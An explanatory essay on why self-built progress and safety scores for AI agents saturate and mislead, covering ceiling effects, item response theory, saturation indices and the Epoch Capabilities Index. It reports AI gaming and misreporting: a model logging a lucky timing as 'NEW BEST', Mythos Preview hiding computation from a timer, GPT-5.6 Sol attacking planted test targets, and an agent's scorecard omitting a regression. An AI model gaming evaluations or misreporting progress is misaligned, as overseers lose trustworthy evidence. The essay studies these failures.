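# Why self-built progress scores for AI agents saturate and mislead their builders

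## What a self-built progress score is and how it is made

A progress score, also called an internal index, is a number that a project's builders create to track how capable or how safe their AI system has become. Most of these projects build AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions that anyone can run, seldom match the work a particular agent is meant to do. So its builders write their own tasks, rate the agent's output themselves, or combine several results into one figure.

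Builders act on these numbers. A lone developer rewords an instruction to the agent, reruns the tests and keeps the new wording if the number goes up. A company checks its number before releasing a model. The most serious use is in declaring that a model has not reached a danger threshold. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, considered such a threshold in its April 2026 system card (a long report on a new model's tests and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview. The threshold concerned AI that could dramatically speed up AI research, roughly by fitting two years of progress into one. Anthropic had just built an index that combines results on hundreds of benchmarks into one capability figure, and the figure had risen faster than the earlier trend. Anthropic still judged that the model had not crossed the threshold. It attributed the gains to human researchers, and it gave most weight to an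 impression from daily use that the model did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's research staff. It was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model. Anthropic kept using the index, which has its own section in the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.

Laboratories now also offer such numbers to the public. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, covers how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and where the computing power goes. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits on development based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before its later training. A laboratory would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a set milestone.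 Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One is that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns, among other things, to write code and solve science problems.

### From a quality to a number

A hypothetical team of five builds an agent called Packhorse, which fixes bugs and runs small data analyses. Every Friday, the team computes one overall score for it.

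The team first has to name a *construct*, the quality that the score should track. Theirs is "how much useful work Packhorse can do unaided without causing harm". This is already a problem because it combines usefulness and harmlessness, and one can rise while the other falls. A vague construct lets almost any result count as progress. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic review of 445 articles from leading conferences, found that benchmarks for language models often define their key concepts poorly too.

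The next step is to choose the *items*, which are the individual tasks, questions or ratings that feed into the score. One item might be "find out why this program misreads February 29 and repair it". Packhorse has 200 such tasks, each pass or fail. It also has 100 safety prompts, such as a request to delete a customer's backups, and a weekly rating from each of the five team members. The usual mistake at this step is to pick what is easy to check. Builders include a bug that has an automatic test but leave out a week of muddled work with shifting priorities. According to the Mythos Preview card, the model did very well on tasks that were well-defined and verifiable enough to serve as formal evaluations, but the weaknesses reported in a survey of 18 people included managing itself through ambiguous week-long tasks, checking its own work, and taste.

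Then the team runs the tasks and collects the ratings. A crashed server or a wrong setting can spoil a run, and the choice of respondents or the wording of the question can distort a rating. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic cited a survey of how its staff used its models. METR concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample size, the coarse questions and the framing.

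Scoring turns each outcome into points. For Packhorse, automatic tests mark the 200 tasks, a language model (a *model judge*) marks each safety answer as acceptable or unacceptable, and staff give ratings from 0 to 10. A bad marking rule passes poor work or fails good work.

Now the team has three results in different units and wants one number. It puts each on a scale from 0 to 100 and chooses weights:

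H = 0.6T + 0.2S + 0.2R

T is the percentage of tasks passed, S is the percentage of safety prompts handled acceptably, and R is the average staff rating times ten. In the first week Packhorse passes 140 tasks, handles 90 safety prompts acceptably and gets an average rating of 7, so H = 42 + 18 + 14 = 74.

Nobody on the team could say why the first weight is 0.6. With that weight, one more solved task adds half a point to T and 0.3 to the headline score. If one colleague changes a rating from 7 to 8, the average rises by 0.2 and the headline score by 0.4. A colleague's slightly better mood can therefore raise the score more than a bug fix that lets the agent solve another task.

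Adding the parts loses information, because very different results can produce the same total. If Packhorse handles six fewer safety prompts acceptably but solves four more tasks, its headline score stays at 74. Aries-Serpent's *AI Agency Intuitiveness Score V3.0*, from another small project, shows its arithmetic. Three of its six components score 96, 98 and 97 out of 100, carry weights of 10, 15 and 20 percent, and contribute 9.6, 14.7 and 19.4 points. The weights hardly matter when the scores are this close, because any weighted average of these three falls between 96 and 98.

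The team then compares the total with last week's. That comparison is fair only if only the agent has changed, but in a live project somebody has usually also repaired a task, swapped the model judge or rewritten a prompt.

The last step is deciding what to do with the score. Packhorse keeps the week's changes if H went up. That rule is crude, but it is better than the more common practice of having no rule, where people look at the number first and decide afterwards what would have worried them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's November release, made this complaint about a threshold for biological and chemical weapons. The biology results had improved, Anthropic judged them not yet high enough, and Mowshowitz asked what higher number would have triggered the threshold. Mowshowitz agreed with that verdict and thought that most such judgments turn out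 well, but objected that the method might miss the model for which the answer should change.

### Reliability, validity and two kinds of error

*Reliability* is how consistent a score would be if the team repeated the measurement. Suppose the team runs an unchanged Packhorse twice on the same Friday and it passes 140 tasks, then 134. A weekly gain of fewer than six tasks would then mean very little. Human ratings can vary much more. For Anthropic's September 2026 system card on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, chemistry experts rated how much Mythos 5.1 would help someone develop a weapon, using a scale from 0 to 4 with a written description of each point. Two of the experts found its help comparable to a knowledgeable expert's. A third gave it 0, which meant it offered nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search.

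*Validity* is how well the evidence supports the conclusion people draw from a score. Say the team took its 200 bugs from public code, and the model inside Packhorse saw the published repairs during training. Packhorse might then reliably pass 190 tasks every Friday and still fail on a bug that nobody has fixed before. The score would support the claim that Packhorse can reproduce known repairs, but not the claim that it can repair new bugs. Kearns (2026) writes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that users and policymakers care whether a system can do mathematics, not how it does on a particular mathematics benchmark. If the link between the benchmark score and the ability is weak, a high score may be irrelevant or misleading, according to *Measuring what Matters*.

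The two ideas correspond loosely to two kinds of error. One can write a measured score as

measured score = true score + systematic error + random error

where the true score is what a faultless measurement would give. Random error differs from run to run and is as likely to help as to hurt. Systematic error pushes the same way every time.

Averaging repeated runs reduces only the random part of the error. If the random errors of separate runs are independent and have a standard deviation (their typical size) of σ, the average of n runs has a standard deviation of σ/√n. Suppose Packhorse's pass rate varies by about 3 points between runs. Averaging nine runs reduces that to about 1 point. But suppose the automatic tests also reject the same ten correct repairs in every run, which lowers each score by 5 points. The average is then also 5 points too low, and the team would be more confident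 in it because it varies less.

Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview documents cases of systematic error. One bug limited models to a context of 200,000 tokens (the chunks of text a model reads) even when they could handle a million, and Anthropic reran its evaluations of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, after finding it. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the grading had marked some successful submissions as incorrect. More runs under the same conditions would have repeated these errors, so someone had to examine the setup.

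The card also includes an example of random error. A user had asked Mythos Preview to make a piece of code faster. After it ran out of real improvements, the model did about 160 more experiments, most of them reruns of identical code. The model noted a stable median of about 7.58 microseconds, but it recorded one run of 7.473 as "NEW BEST". Anthropic put that result about two standard deviations from the typical one. If the timings followed a bell-shaped distribution, the chance of at least one run that fast in 160 tries was about 97 percent, even with no improvement in the code. Averaging repeated runs reduces random error, but keeping only the best run makes random variation look like progress.

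Kearns hopes that averaging will similarly help across tests, so that many separate measurements of mathematical reasoning together give a better estimate than a single benchmark, which may be faulty. This works to the extent that the benchmarks' faults are independent. If the answers to all the benchmarks have leaked into the training data, every score will be too high, and so will the average.

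### Bob's independence scorecard

Bob is an AI agent that works on software projects and blogs about its work. When its creator, Erik, asked how far along it was toward independence, Bob had no good answer, so it built a progress score. *Building an Independence Scorecard for AI Agents* (Bob, 2026) describes eight levels, from L1 (runs on a schedule) to L8 (earns enough to pay for its own computing). Each level being measured had a handful of metrics, colored Green, Yellow or Red. One metric for L2 (reliability) was the share of sessions blocked by something outside the agent's control, which was Green below 20 percent and Red above 40 percent.

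Bob ruled out subjective assessments and wanted a command behind every metric, but one metric in the table for L3 (self-correction) has "manual assessment" as its source. That metric is how often the agent repairs failures in the automatic checks on its code. Bob also set the color boundaries from values it had already observed. For example, it had 32 automatic checks that run before each code change, and the boundary for Green was 25.

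In *Climbing Four Independence Levels in Eight Days*, Bob reported that eight days after the baseline of March 2, 2026, L3, L4 and L5 were at 100 percent and L6, the ability to do paid work, had stalled at 60. The baseline figures make the climb look smaller. On the first day, L5 already had three Green metrics out of three and L4 had five out of five. L4 then gained a sixth metric, the number of code changes waiting for Erik's review, which turned Red and was later reported Green. It may not have ended Green, because the target was fewer than 8 and Bob gives the final queue as 5 in the text but 8 in the table. At L3 one metric changed, the only one Bob judged by hand. Bob had written a useful program that watches for failed checks and sorts them into nine types. But the missing ability had been to fix failures such as an expired key without Erik, and none of the functions Bob lists renews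 a key.

Meanwhile, the blocked rate at L2 rose from 30 percent to 100 percent, then fell only to 55 percent, still well past the scorecard's threshold for Red. Bob reported these figures and concluded that an agent can be blocked and still productive, which may well be true, but did not mention that a lower-level metric had gone from Yellow to Red while the higher levels reached 100 percent. The 60 percent for L6 is also odd, because Bob counts three Green metrics out of five, while the table above that count shows four.

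A deeper problem is that "independence" on Bob's scorecard mixes what the agent can do with what Erik lets it do, so a change in either one moves the percentages. On the eighth day, Bob gained permission to merge some kinds of its own code changes without review, and listed this among the things that completed L4. L6 stalled because three other changes still needed Erik's approval. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that autonomy can be a deliberate choice by the developer, who can give an agent with fixed abilities more or less of it.

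The exercise had some use. Bob had guessed that it was about halfway through L3, while the first measurement put it nearer 80 percent and revealed a specific gap. But 18 of the 20 metrics across L2 to L5 were already Green at baseline. Unless Bob added metrics or moved the boundaries, only two could still improve in color, no matter how much more capable the agent became.

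## Why a bounded score stops responding near its top

Bob's scorecard, with nearly every metric Green from the start, had a *ceiling effect*, which means that results cluster near the highest score a test can give and differences above that point don't show. For example, if a class of good spellers gets twenty easy words, most of the children will score twenty out of twenty, and the teacher can't tell which of them could also spell "rhododendron". A child who scores twenty and then improves over the year will score twenty again in June.

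Health researchers found the same problem when doctors wanted to use questionnaires to monitor individual patients. McHorney and Tarlov (1995), in *Individual-patient monitoring in clinical practice*, examined five general health surveys and proposed that a scale fails if more than 15 percent of people get the best possible score or more than 15 percent get the worst. All four surveys with published figures had scales that far exceeded that limit. On the Nottingham Health Profile, between 48 and 78 percent of people in community studies had the best score, depending on the scale. McHorney and Tarlov were not surprised, because the surveys tended to treat health as the absence of limitations. A marathon runner would get the same top score as someone who can dress and climb stairs. Many agent scores work the same way, because builders list things that went wrong and count how many no longer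 do.

In *Quality criteria were proposed for measurement properties of health status questionnaires*, Terwee and colleagues (2007) included the 15 percent threshold in a general list of criteria, and researchers still apply it. In *The Swedish RAND-36*, a study of another health survey, 64.2 percent of respondents had the top score on a scale for whether emotional problems limit daily activities.

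The line is only a convention, and a different rule can reverse the result. *Translation, Cultural Adaptation, and Psychometric Properties of the Danish Version* evaluates the Anti-Clot Treatment Scale, a questionnaire about satisfaction with treatment. It found that 10.3 percent of patients had the maximum of 75 points, so the total score passed. But 43.1 percent scored above 69 points, too close to the top for the scale to detect any further improvement.

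The second method suits a builder better, because a builder has one agent rather than a group of patients. It compares the room left above the score with the noise in the score. If Packhorse's pass rate varies by about 3 points from run to run, two single runs have to differ by about 8 points (1.96 × √2 × 3) before the team can rule out chance at the usual 95 percent level. From 92 percent upward, even a jump to a perfect score might be luck. Runs vary less near the top, so the 92 percent threshold is somewhat higher in practice.

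### What one task can reveal

Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, puts the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of items on one scale. In its simplest version, the chance p that a system of ability θ passes an item of difficulty b is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of passing, p, is 50 percent. Plotted against ability, p forms an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of passing by e, about 2.7, at every ability level. But the pass rate cannot go above 1, so the same improvement raises it less and less as it approaches 1.

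Suppose all 200 of Packhorse's tasks are equally difficult.

| Ability above task difficulty | Chance of passing | Expected passes out of 200 | Passes gained by the last unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 100.0 | – |
| 1 | 73.1% | 146.2 | 46.2 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 176.2 | 30.0 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 190.5 | 14.3 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 196.4 | 5.9 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 198.7 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 199.5 | 0.8 |

The first unit of ability adds 46 solved tasks, and the sixth adds less than one. A team that watched only the score would conclude that progress had nearly stopped, although the agent improved by the same amount at every step. Mixing easy and hard tasks spreads the steep part of the curve over a wider range of ability, but the score still flattens once the agent is well past the hardest task.

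The pass rate also determines how precisely a result locates the agent's ability. That depends on how quickly the chance of passing changes with ability, which is the slope of the curve, and on how much a single result varies by luck. For this curve the slope is p(1 − p), and the variance of one pass-or-fail result is also p(1 − p). Statisticians define an item's information as the slope squared divided by the variance:

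information = [p(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p)] = p(1 − p)

A task gives the most information about an agent's ability when the agent's pass rate, p, is 0.5, where the information equals 0.25. It falls to 0.09 at a 90 percent pass rate and about 0.01 at 99 percent, so roughly 25 tasks with a 99 percent pass rate give as much information as one that the agent passes half the time. Information adds up over independent tasks, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total. With 200 tasks, the standard error is 0.14 units at a 50 percent pass rate and 0.71 at 99 percent.

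Near its maximum, a bounded score hides losses as well as gains. Suppose Packhorse is 8 units above the hardest task in its suite and a bad update takes it down to 6. Even if every task were as hard as the hardest, the expected score would fall only from 199.9 to 199.5, and the weakened agent would still get a perfect 200 in about six runs out of ten. On a new kind of task 7 units harder than the hardest in the suite, the same update would cut its success rate from 73 to 27 percent. A perfect score after an update is therefore poor evidence that the agent still performs as well on tasks harder than those in the suite.

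Scores on real tests can also level off well below 100 percent. If Packhorse's automatic tests always reject ten correct repairs, its practical ceiling is 95. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI says it believes that HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, is approaching a "noise ceiling" for frontier models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.0 on it and GPT-6 Astra 58.3, with scores adjusted for answer length. On HealthBench Professional, a version for clinicians' work, the same two models scored 60.5 and 64.7. Because a raw score such as 58 does not look like a ceiling, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of AI evaluation and safety research, reject any universal cut-off on the raw score and look instead at whether the best models still differ by more than the noise.

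### An index of saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) turned that idea into a formula and applied it to 60 text-based benchmarks. It defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the benchmark's practical ceiling. If the scores are indistinguishable but still far below the ceiling, the benchmark has only stagnated, and a better generation of models may spread them out again.

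The calculation starts from the scores of the best model, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, on a test with n items:

SE = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / n^α ), with α = 0.5 by default

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = e^(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the difference, so R is the gap between first and fifth place measured in standard errors. The index is 1 when the gap is zero and falls toward 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues call values between 0.01 and 0.3 "low", values from 0.7 "high", and values from 0.9 "very high".

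When the exponent α is 1, every item counts fully, as in an ordinary standard error. The benchmarks in the study range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, so the largest would then get tiny standard errors and hardly ever look saturated. The default α of 0.5 treats a test as if it had only the square root of its actual number of items.

Suppose a benchmark has 400 items, the best model scores 0.96 and the fifth scores 0.93. By default the 400 items count as 20, so SE is about 0.072, R is 0.42 and the index is 0.84, or "high". If all 400 items count, SE drops to 0.016, R rises to 1.86 and the index is 0.03, or "low". With α = 0, which ignores the size of the test, the index is 0.99.

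A benchmark can have a low saturation index even when its top models are statistically indistinguishable. The index here is 0.03, but the two models' scores are only 1.86 standard errors apart. By the same paper's criterion, a gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as real at the 95 percent level.

The formula also has no term for closeness to the ceiling, because Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score in place of the true ceiling. If the two scores were 0.31 and 0.28 instead, the index would rise to 0.96, even though the best model would fail more than two thirds of the items. The index therefore doesn't distinguish saturation from stagnation, although their definition does. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that the two are hard to tell apart in practice, because good estimates of noise and of a benchmark's true ceiling are rare.

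With the default settings, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had a high or very high index, 14 of them very high. The saturated share was 42.9 percent among benchmarks released in the previous 24 months and 54.5 percent among those older than 60 months. That trend was not statistically significant on its own, but when the researchers analyzed all the properties together, age and number of items were the two most consistent predictors. Tests with more items were less saturated. Some of the link between size and saturation comes from the formula itself, since a larger n shrinks the standard error and so lowers the index for any given gap.

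Keeping the test data private did not seem to protect a benchmark from saturating. Many builders of self-built scores never publish their tasks and might assume that this protects them. The evidence is thin, because only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, but the result is plausible. Even if secrecy keeps a model from memorizing the answers, the model can still improve until it answers the questions correctly on its own. Benchmarks written by experts held up better than others of a similar age.

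The count of 29 "highly saturated" benchmarks depends on choices the researchers made when building the index. When they counted every item fully, only 18.3 percent of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, though most moved only to a neighboring one. The ranking from least to most saturated was fairly stable, with a rank correlation of 0.92. A small team that copies the formula, perhaps with its agent's last five versions in place of five models, will face the same problem, so it should choose the exponent and the cut-off before it computes anything.

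### Solved, or out of questions

Saturation can be good news. Akhtar and colleagues stress that when top models cluster near the ceiling of a valid benchmark, they may simply have mastered the task. A team that wants its agent to convert dates between formats, and has a sound test of that, should be glad when the score reaches 100 percent and stays there. The team doesn't need to add harder dates just to make the score move again.

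That reading works when the construct is as narrow as the test. "How much useful work Packhorse can do unaided" has no natural maximum, so a perfect score on 200 bugs can only mean that the team has run out of bugs of that sort. A quick check is to write a few dozen new tasks from the same kind of work, without looking at what the agent finds easy. If it passes those too, it has probably mastered that kind of work, but more tasks of the same kind won't show whether that work was ever a good stand-in for the construct.

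In *When Self-Improvement Saturates* (2026), Bob, the agent with the independence scorecard, describes an automated loop for improving gptme, a piece of agent software. The loop proposes a change to the code, runs a test suite and keeps the change only if the score rises. On March 18, 2026, gptme reached a perfect 1.000 on a suite of 16 checks called practical5, and the loop then ran for 11 days without an improvement. No change can raise a perfect score, so the loop had to reject excellent changes along with useless ones, since both scored 1.000. By Bob's count, it rejected 31 of 35 attempts.

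Nobody noticed because the monitoring measured activity. A second account, *When Your Benchmark Scores 100%* (Bob, 2026), gives the status line that appeared throughout the day: "healthy (2 experiments, 20/30 iterations today)". The basic failure is clear, although the two posts disagree about the 35 attempts. In the first, all 35 come after the last improvement, while the second also gives 35 as the number of runs it took to reach the perfect score. At the stated 15 runs a day, 11 days would have produced about 165 runs.

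The strict rule wasted only computing time. If the loop had instead kept every change that did not lower the score, it would have accepted any damage that the 16 checks missed.

Bob replaced practical5 with a harder suite of 19 checks and kept the old one to catch regressions, meaning tasks the agent now does worse than before. That is a sensible use for a solved test, which measures little further progress but can still show a drop from 1.000 worth investigating. Bob also proposed an alarm that goes off if the last ten attempts all scored 1.0 and the loop kept none of them, and wrote that the useful tasks are those in the "30-70% difficulty band". The formula for item information, p(1 − p), roughly supports this, since at a pass rate of 30 or 70 percent it gives 0.21, or 84 percent of the maximum.

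Other parts of the repair are less sound. Bob wanted to move on to the next suite once the new one reached 0.98. If its 19 checks count equally, the highest score short of perfect is 18/19, about 0.947, so the loop would have to reach the maximum again before moving on. Bob also took the lack of accepted changes on the new suite as a "good sign that there's room to improve". But the old suite had produced no accepted changes for 11 days because there was no room left, so one has to look at the score itself to tell whether improvement is possible.

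### Tests that can only rule things out

More depended on the saturated test at Anthropic. Its earlier system cards reported results on a suite of automated research tasks. A model that failed them lacked skills it would probably need to speed up AI research, but passing them did not prove that it could. The tasks were therefore well suited to ruling out that danger only while models kept failing them.

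By April 2026, Anthropic had reported that Claude Mythos Preview, like the models just before it, exceeded the suite's thresholds for top human performance. It concluded that the suite no longer gave evidence that capabilities fell short of the danger level. It stopped reporting the tasks scored from 0 to 1 because they did not distinguish between recent generations of models. To decide whether capabilities had reached that level, Anthropic relied on other evidence, including a small staff survey.

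Anthropic kept reporting the tasks it called unbounded. One scores how much a model speeds up a piece of low-level code. Claude Opus 4.5 reached about 252 times the original speed and Mythos Preview 399. On another task, which involves training a language model, the average speedup rose from 16.5 to 34 to 51.9 over three models. These scores can keep rising, so they still rank the models, but they no longer rule anything out. Anthropic had equated a speedup of more than 4 on the training task with four to eight hours of human work, and all three models far exceeded that.

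The label "unbounded" also doesn't quite fit every task in the list. One task, writing a compiler, is scored by the percentage of complex tests passed, which cannot exceed 100. Mythos Preview scored 77.2 percent on it, short of the 90 percent that Anthropic equated with 40 hours of work. Of the listed tasks with a 40-hour threshold, this was the only one where the model fell below it.

Open-ended scores have their own weaknesses. On the speedup task, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 190 with the standard scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps, and 427 with an experimental one. The second score is higher than the newer model's. Cheating can also raise an open-ended score without limit, whereas on a test scored from 0 to 1 it can add at most the distance to 1. In the training task, Mythos Preview moved the relevant computation to a function that wasn't timed, leaving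 only a lookup in the timed part. Anthropic flagged such runs and excluded them.

### Safety scores near 100 percent

Builders want a safety score to sit at its ceiling, which makes the ceiling easy to mistake for proof. Suppose an agent passes n independent safety trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is f, the chance of that clean record is (1 − f)^n. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean record at least 5 percent of the time solves

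(1 − f)^n = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so we can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Nothing in the record shows that it is lower.

Packhorse has 100 safety prompts. A perfect result on them is compatible with a failure rate of about 3 percent, by the rule that n trials without a failure are compatible with a rate of up to about 3/n. If users send it 2,000 risky requests a month, that could mean 60 failures. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the team would need 30,000 trials without a failure. Running the same 100 prompts 300 times would not be enough, because that only measures those 100 prompts more exactly. The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use. If attackers invent a trick that none of the prompts contains, 3/n puts no limit on how often it works.

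OpenAI made the same point about a test in which a model working on very hard hacking challenges could cheat by attacking planted targets in the testing system. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on them 55.4 percent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI wrote that Astra's zero does not establish that the model would respect every boundary in real use. In simulated office work reported in the same card, Astra caused no service disruptions without a policy telling it when to ask for confirmation, but caused them 0.3 percent of the time with the policy, which should have made it more careful. Most likely, the true rate was low but never zero, and the two figures differ only by chance because there were so few disruptions.

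The percentage scale also makes large safety gains look small. On a test of indirect prompt injection, where outsiders hide instructions in material that an agent reads, Astra raised the defense's success rate from 96.23 to 99.79 percent. That is a gain of 3.6 points, but failures fell by a factor of 18, from 3.77 to 0.21 percent. On the S-shaped curve, it is as big a step as going from 50 to about 95 percent. Near the top, it is better to report the failure rate, which also makes the risk from repeated attacks easier to estimate. At 0.21 percent per attempt, an attacker with 15 independent tries would succeed at least once about 3 percent of the time. On a separate set of attacks curated by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for such weaknesses, the estimated attack success rate over 15 attempts was 8.5 percent for a version of Astra with safeguards.

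OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that recent models did almost perfectly on the company's standard test of requests for forbidden content, which therefore "no longer provides a useful signal of incremental changes". OpenAI planned to stop publishing that test and reported a harder set called Production Benchmarks, which it had introduced with ChatGPT agent. These use longer conversations modeled on real traffic. They showed that gpt-5-main, the faster of the two principal GPT-5 models, was significantly worse than GPT-4o in two categories, threatening hate and sexual exploitation, although OpenAI's reviewers judged the failures in the second to be of low severity.

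OpenAI still used Production Benchmarks for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but by then it had dropped two older prompt-injection tests because recent models had saturated them. The score on a newer test, which measures whether a model follows developers' instructions over users', had already reached 99.99 percent.

Scores on a harder test can be more difficult to interpret, however. In its addendum to the GPT-5 card on sensitive conversations, OpenAI explained that it built the new items around cases its existing models handled poorly, so the error rates do not represent average traffic. A score of 80 percent on such a set does not mean that one in five conversations goes wrong. Because the older models' mistakes helped determine the test items, a new model that makes just as many mistakes, but different ones, will also look better than they do. OpenAI allowed for this in its tests of jailbreaks,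 prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. It noted that earlier models were bound to score lower on attacks written to defeat them, and it took half the prompts from an attacker model that it had not used to produce training data.

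## Putting old and new tests on one open-ended scale

A team that replaces a solved test with a harder one can't directly compare new scores with old ones. For example, Packhorse's 98 percent on the old suite and 50 percent on the new one can't be plotted as a single trend. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, calls this a core problem in studying trends, because benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Item response theory can put both tests on one scale if at least one system has taken both.

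Suppose version 1 of Packhorse passes 100 of the 200 old tasks and version 2 passes 176. The team then writes 200 harder tasks. Version 2 passes 24 of them, and version 3 passes 100. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the tasks within each suite are equally hard.

| Version | Old suite | New suite | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | not run | 0 |
| 2 | 88% | 12% | 2 |
| 3 | not run | 50% | 4 |

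Version 1 passes half the old tasks, so its ability equals their difficulty, and the team can call that level 0. Version 2 passes 88 percent of the old tasks, which puts it two units higher, at 2. It passes only 12 percent of the new tasks, so they lie two units above it, at 4. Version 3 passes half of the new tasks, so it is also at 4. The team can now estimate that version 3 is four units ahead of version 1, although the two never took the same test. It can check this estimate by running version 3 on the old tasks, of which the model predicts it would pass about 196.

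The estimated distance between the two suites depends on version 2's scores. If luck moved its score on the old suite by three points in either direction, its estimated ability would move by about 0.3 units, which is tolerable. But if it had scored 97 percent on the old suite, three points down would put it 2.8 units above the old tasks, and three points up would give a perfect score, which sets no upper limit on its estimated ability. The distance between the suites would then be mostly guesswork. A team should therefore write its harder suite while the old one can still measure the agent, and run several versions of the agent on both.

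### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, applied this method to public benchmarks, and Epoch AI publishes the result as the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. Epoch AI launched it with nearly 40 benchmarks. The index treats each whole benchmark as a single item and uses this formula:

performance of model m on benchmark b = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

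C is the model's capability, which Epoch AI reports as its ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is its slope, which sets how quickly scores change when capability is close to difficulty. The slope is the only addition to the formula for single tasks.

Epoch AI illustrates the slope with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4.

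| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The last row follows from the formula. For a score to rise from 20 to 80 percent, α(C − D) has to rise from −ln 4 to ln 4, a change of 2.77, so the distance in ECI points is 2.77/α. ARC-AGI separates models of similar strength well, but scores on it go from near zero to near perfect within a short stretch of progress. WeirdML stays useful for much longer but separates similar models less well across its whole range. A ten-point gain in raw score therefore represents far more progress on WeirdML than on ARC-AGI.

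Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from a large table of scores with many gaps, looking for the values that make the observed scores most plausible. The fit doesn't use release dates, company names or amounts of computing power. The method is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for every quantity. Epoch AI reports the average for each model and an interval that should contain the true value with 90 percent probability. One number per model is a reasonable summary only if models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks.

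The fit doesn't determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding 7 to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, then rescaling everything else linearly to match. These two anchor models have exact scores by definition, and the interval for any other model shows how uncertain its distance from them is. Because the zero point and unit are arbitrary, a model at 150 isn't 15 percent more capable than one at 130.

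The ECI formula has no maximum, as Epoch AI writes, but the benchmarks still limit what it can measure. Before fitting, Epoch AI trims every score to between 0.001 and 0.999, because the formula can't produce a perfect score at any finite capability. By the table's slope, a rise from 99 to 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI, which a few lucky answers could produce, would correspond to 11 ECI points, more than half the distance between the two anchor models.

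Epoch AI guards against this by including a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9, after an adjustment that puts the benchmarks on a common range. Once a model qualifies, its scores outside those limits count too. Under this rule, even a model that scored above 0.9 on every benchmark would get no ECI.

Long before that point, the estimate gets vaguer. Epoch AI lets a benchmark's noise shrink toward the ends of its range, with a standard deviation of 2σ√(μ(1 − μ)), where μ is the expected score and σ the noise at a score of 50 percent. Dividing that by the steepness of the curve gives the rough uncertainty, in ECI points, of a capability estimate from one benchmark:

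uncertainty ≈ 2σ / (α√(μ(1 − μ)))

With a σ of 0.1, the center of Epoch AI's initial assumption, and ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21, the uncertainty is 1.9 points when a model scores 50 percent, 3.2 points at 90 percent and 9.6 points at 99 percent. Combining many benchmarks reduces the uncertainty, but, as with easy tasks, combining many nearly solved ones reduces it only a little.

Epoch AI's published figures may already show this effect. They give Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, a score of 154.0 with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. The interval extends further above the score than below it, as expected when easier benchmarks rule out low values and few hard ones rule out high values.

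Errors in the tests also carry over into the index, and a builder who doesn't correct for them will mistake a test's practical ceiling for a limit of the agent. If guessing earns 25 percent on a multiple-choice test and faulty answer keys cap scores at 95 percent, a raw score of 60 percent is halfway between the two. In an analysis of WeirdML's second version, Epoch AI corrected for both guessing and the ceiling by subtracting the guessing rate from the raw score and dividing by the difference between the ceiling and the guessing rate. Applied to the example, this gives (60 − 25)/(95 − 25), or 50 percent.

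### Anthropic's version and its slope ratio

The capability index in the Claude Mythos Preview card is the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of that part of the card, lists the method's advantages for a laboratory: it tolerates missing results and shows which benchmarks are below a model's level. According to a companion page, *Epoch AI*, Anthropic used about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few results connect the public and internal data, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. Those few results serve the same purpose as version 2 did for Packhorse.

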